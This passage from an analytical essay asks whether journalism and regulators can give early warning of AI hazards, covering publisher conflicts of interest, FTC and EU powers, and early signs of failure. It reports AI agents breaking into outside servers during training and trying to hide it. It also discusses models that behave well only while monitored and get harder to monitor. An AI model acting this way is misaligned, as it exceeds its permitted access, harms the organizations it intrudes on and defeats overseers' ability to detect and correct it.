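A publisher that depends on payments from an AI company may hesitate to offend it. A publisher that is suing the company has a reason to make it look bad, and the company can cite the lawsuit to dismiss the publisher's reporting even if the lawsuit doesn't influence its reporters. The tracker counts deals and disputes but does not measure whether they change coverage. The closest evidence is Gurun and Butler's finding about local newspapers and their advertisers. Licensing may have a weaker effect than advertising, because an advertiser can leave within days while a licensing contract often lasts for years. But a publisher may soften its coverage of a company as their contract nears renewal.

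Several publishers with such deals have nonetheless embarrassed their partners. News Corp licensed its articles to OpenAI in 2024, and its *Wall Street Journal* was the first to report the dismissal of the three researchers. OpenAI has paid for Axios to open local newsrooms, yet Axios reported the tens of thousands of incidents and the fears of OpenAI's employees. Reuters licensed its news to Meta less than a year before it exposed Meta's rules for chatbots. The deals did not prevent these stories, but we cannot tell from these examples whether an editor somewhere dropped a story or assigned nobody to look for one.

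Foundations also pay for some coverage of AI. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism funds reporters at established newsrooms, and some of its donors want the public to take the risks of AI more seriously. Even if donors never interfere with a story, they influence which subjects get a full-time reporter. Their money probably increases coverage of catastrophic risks compared with, say, the effects of AI on wages. This should reduce misses but may also increase false alarms. The funding also gives companies an easy way to discredit an accurate story.

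Grants from the OpenAI Foundation carry the opposite risk. The October grants averaged about $300,000, enough to matter to a small organization. At least one, to Trusting News, paid for AI literacy and software tools rather than investigative reporting. Newsrooms that accept money from either side should disclose it beside their stories on AI.

### An authority able and willing to act

The fifth condition is partly met. Several authorities are investigating AI companies, but the press seems less able to influence those with the clearest powers to withdraw a model.

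| Authority | What seems to have prompted it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission | A series of incidents, some of which the press exposed | Demand documents and testimony, and sue |
| Members of Congress | Hugging Face breach | Ask questions, but issue subpoenas only with the majority's support |
| California's attorney general | Hugging Face breach | Seek up to $1 million for a violation of SB 53 |
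| European Commission | OpenAI's report on the wiki, or Reuters | Demand information, impose fines, restrict or withdraw a model in the EU |
| Australian government | OpenAI's email about Medicare | Secure its own systems and hold an inquiry |

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has gone furthest. On 14 October 2026 it demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that each demand was more than 50 pages long and asked about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on a day when the company was pitching its shares to investors. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) broke the news. Anthropic said the investigation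 could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI promised to engage constructively.

The press probably widened this investigation rather than starting it. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* says the investigation began in the summer. Hugging Face and OpenAI had disclosed their breach by then, but Reuters did not publish its story about the wiki until September.

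The FTC's powers do not fit this hazard well. It has to show that a company treated consumers unfairly or deceived them, for example by exaggerating how safe its products were. If an agent breaks into a foreign government's website during a training run, the company has not obviously deceived any consumer. Documents that the FTC collects through such demands are also exempt from freedom of information requests under federal law, so reporters may not see them unless the agency takes a company to court.

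Members of Congress have had less success. They asked OpenAI for important records "to little avail", as Mission Local put it, and Koch and co-authors cite one member's complaint that the company was refusing to tell them about other incidents. Many of these requests came from Democrats, who were in the minority and could not compel an answer. A majority can, as the House committee's investigation of the 737 MAX showed.

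California's authorities face similar limits. The state's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face breach, but LawAI doubts that he has a clear mandate to intervene over a catastrophic risk if nobody has broken the law. The Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports but has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's committee on privacy and consumer protection, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

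The strongest American intervention came from the Commerce Department. On 12 June 2026 it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to an October article on the legal site Lawfare. This shows that the federal government can remove a model from public use within days. But reporters have so little information about how the government tests models that they can hardly judge what evidence would persuade it to do so again.

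The European Commission has the clearest powers under a published law. It can fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order them to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Such an order would not stop a company from training the model in California or using it internally, as OpenAI was doing when its agents broke into Hugging Face. The Australian government's response to the Medicare breach protected only the government's own data.

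OpenAI responded to the press with new disclosure rules, faster than any of these authorities did. So a warning may work best if it embarrasses the developer, because the developer can stop a training run immediately. But this depends on the developer caring more about its reputation than about delaying the run, and its rivals may keep training in the meantime.

### Early signs

The incidents of 2026 were signs of a hazard, but people disagree about whether the most serious failures would produce such signs. The sixth condition is partly met, and this is the least certain of the six judgments.

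On one view, these incidents were near misses, like the O-ring erosion before Challenger. The same behaviour could cause a worse accident with a more capable model and a more dangerous target, such as a hospital or a power grid. Ziosi and colleagues expect such incidents to become more frequent and more consequential as AI improves. If so, AI is in what Turner called an incubation period, and reporters have plenty to investigate.

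On the other view, the worst failures would come from models that hide their behavior well enough to leave no signs. A model that can tell when people are monitoring it might behave well until it could do serious harm. Some misuse might also give no public warning. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, for example, the first evidence might be that people fell ill. And if AI starts doing AI research by itself, which Ziosi and colleagues treat as a real possibility, models could become much more dangerous in less time than a reporter needs to confirm a story.

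OpenAI's agents tried to hide what they were doing, but people caught them. An agent that breaks into another organization's server has to use a machine whose logs it may not control. This supports the first view only weakly, because nobody would know about agents that hid successfully. Some evidence also suggests that concealment is getting easier. Koch and co-authors point out that OpenAI's own documentation describes its GPT-6 Astra model as harder to monitor.

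A fall in the number of incidents means different things under the two views. Suppose a company's agents misbehave 100 times a month, and 90 of these cases are clumsy enough for someone to notice. The company then trains its models on the cases it has found, which eliminates nine-tenths of the clumsy misbehaviour and none of the rest. Visible incidents fall from 90 a month to 9, but the 10 hidden ones remain and are now the majority. A reporter who counted only visible incidents would make the same mistake as someone who judged BP by its injury rate.

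The best early signs of a hidden failure would probably be internal, such as a test result showing that a model behaved differently when its inputs suggested it was not being monitored. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published unflattering results before, and might publish one like this. If they did not, a reporter would need an employee willing to disclose it, and in California that employee could be fired for doing so.
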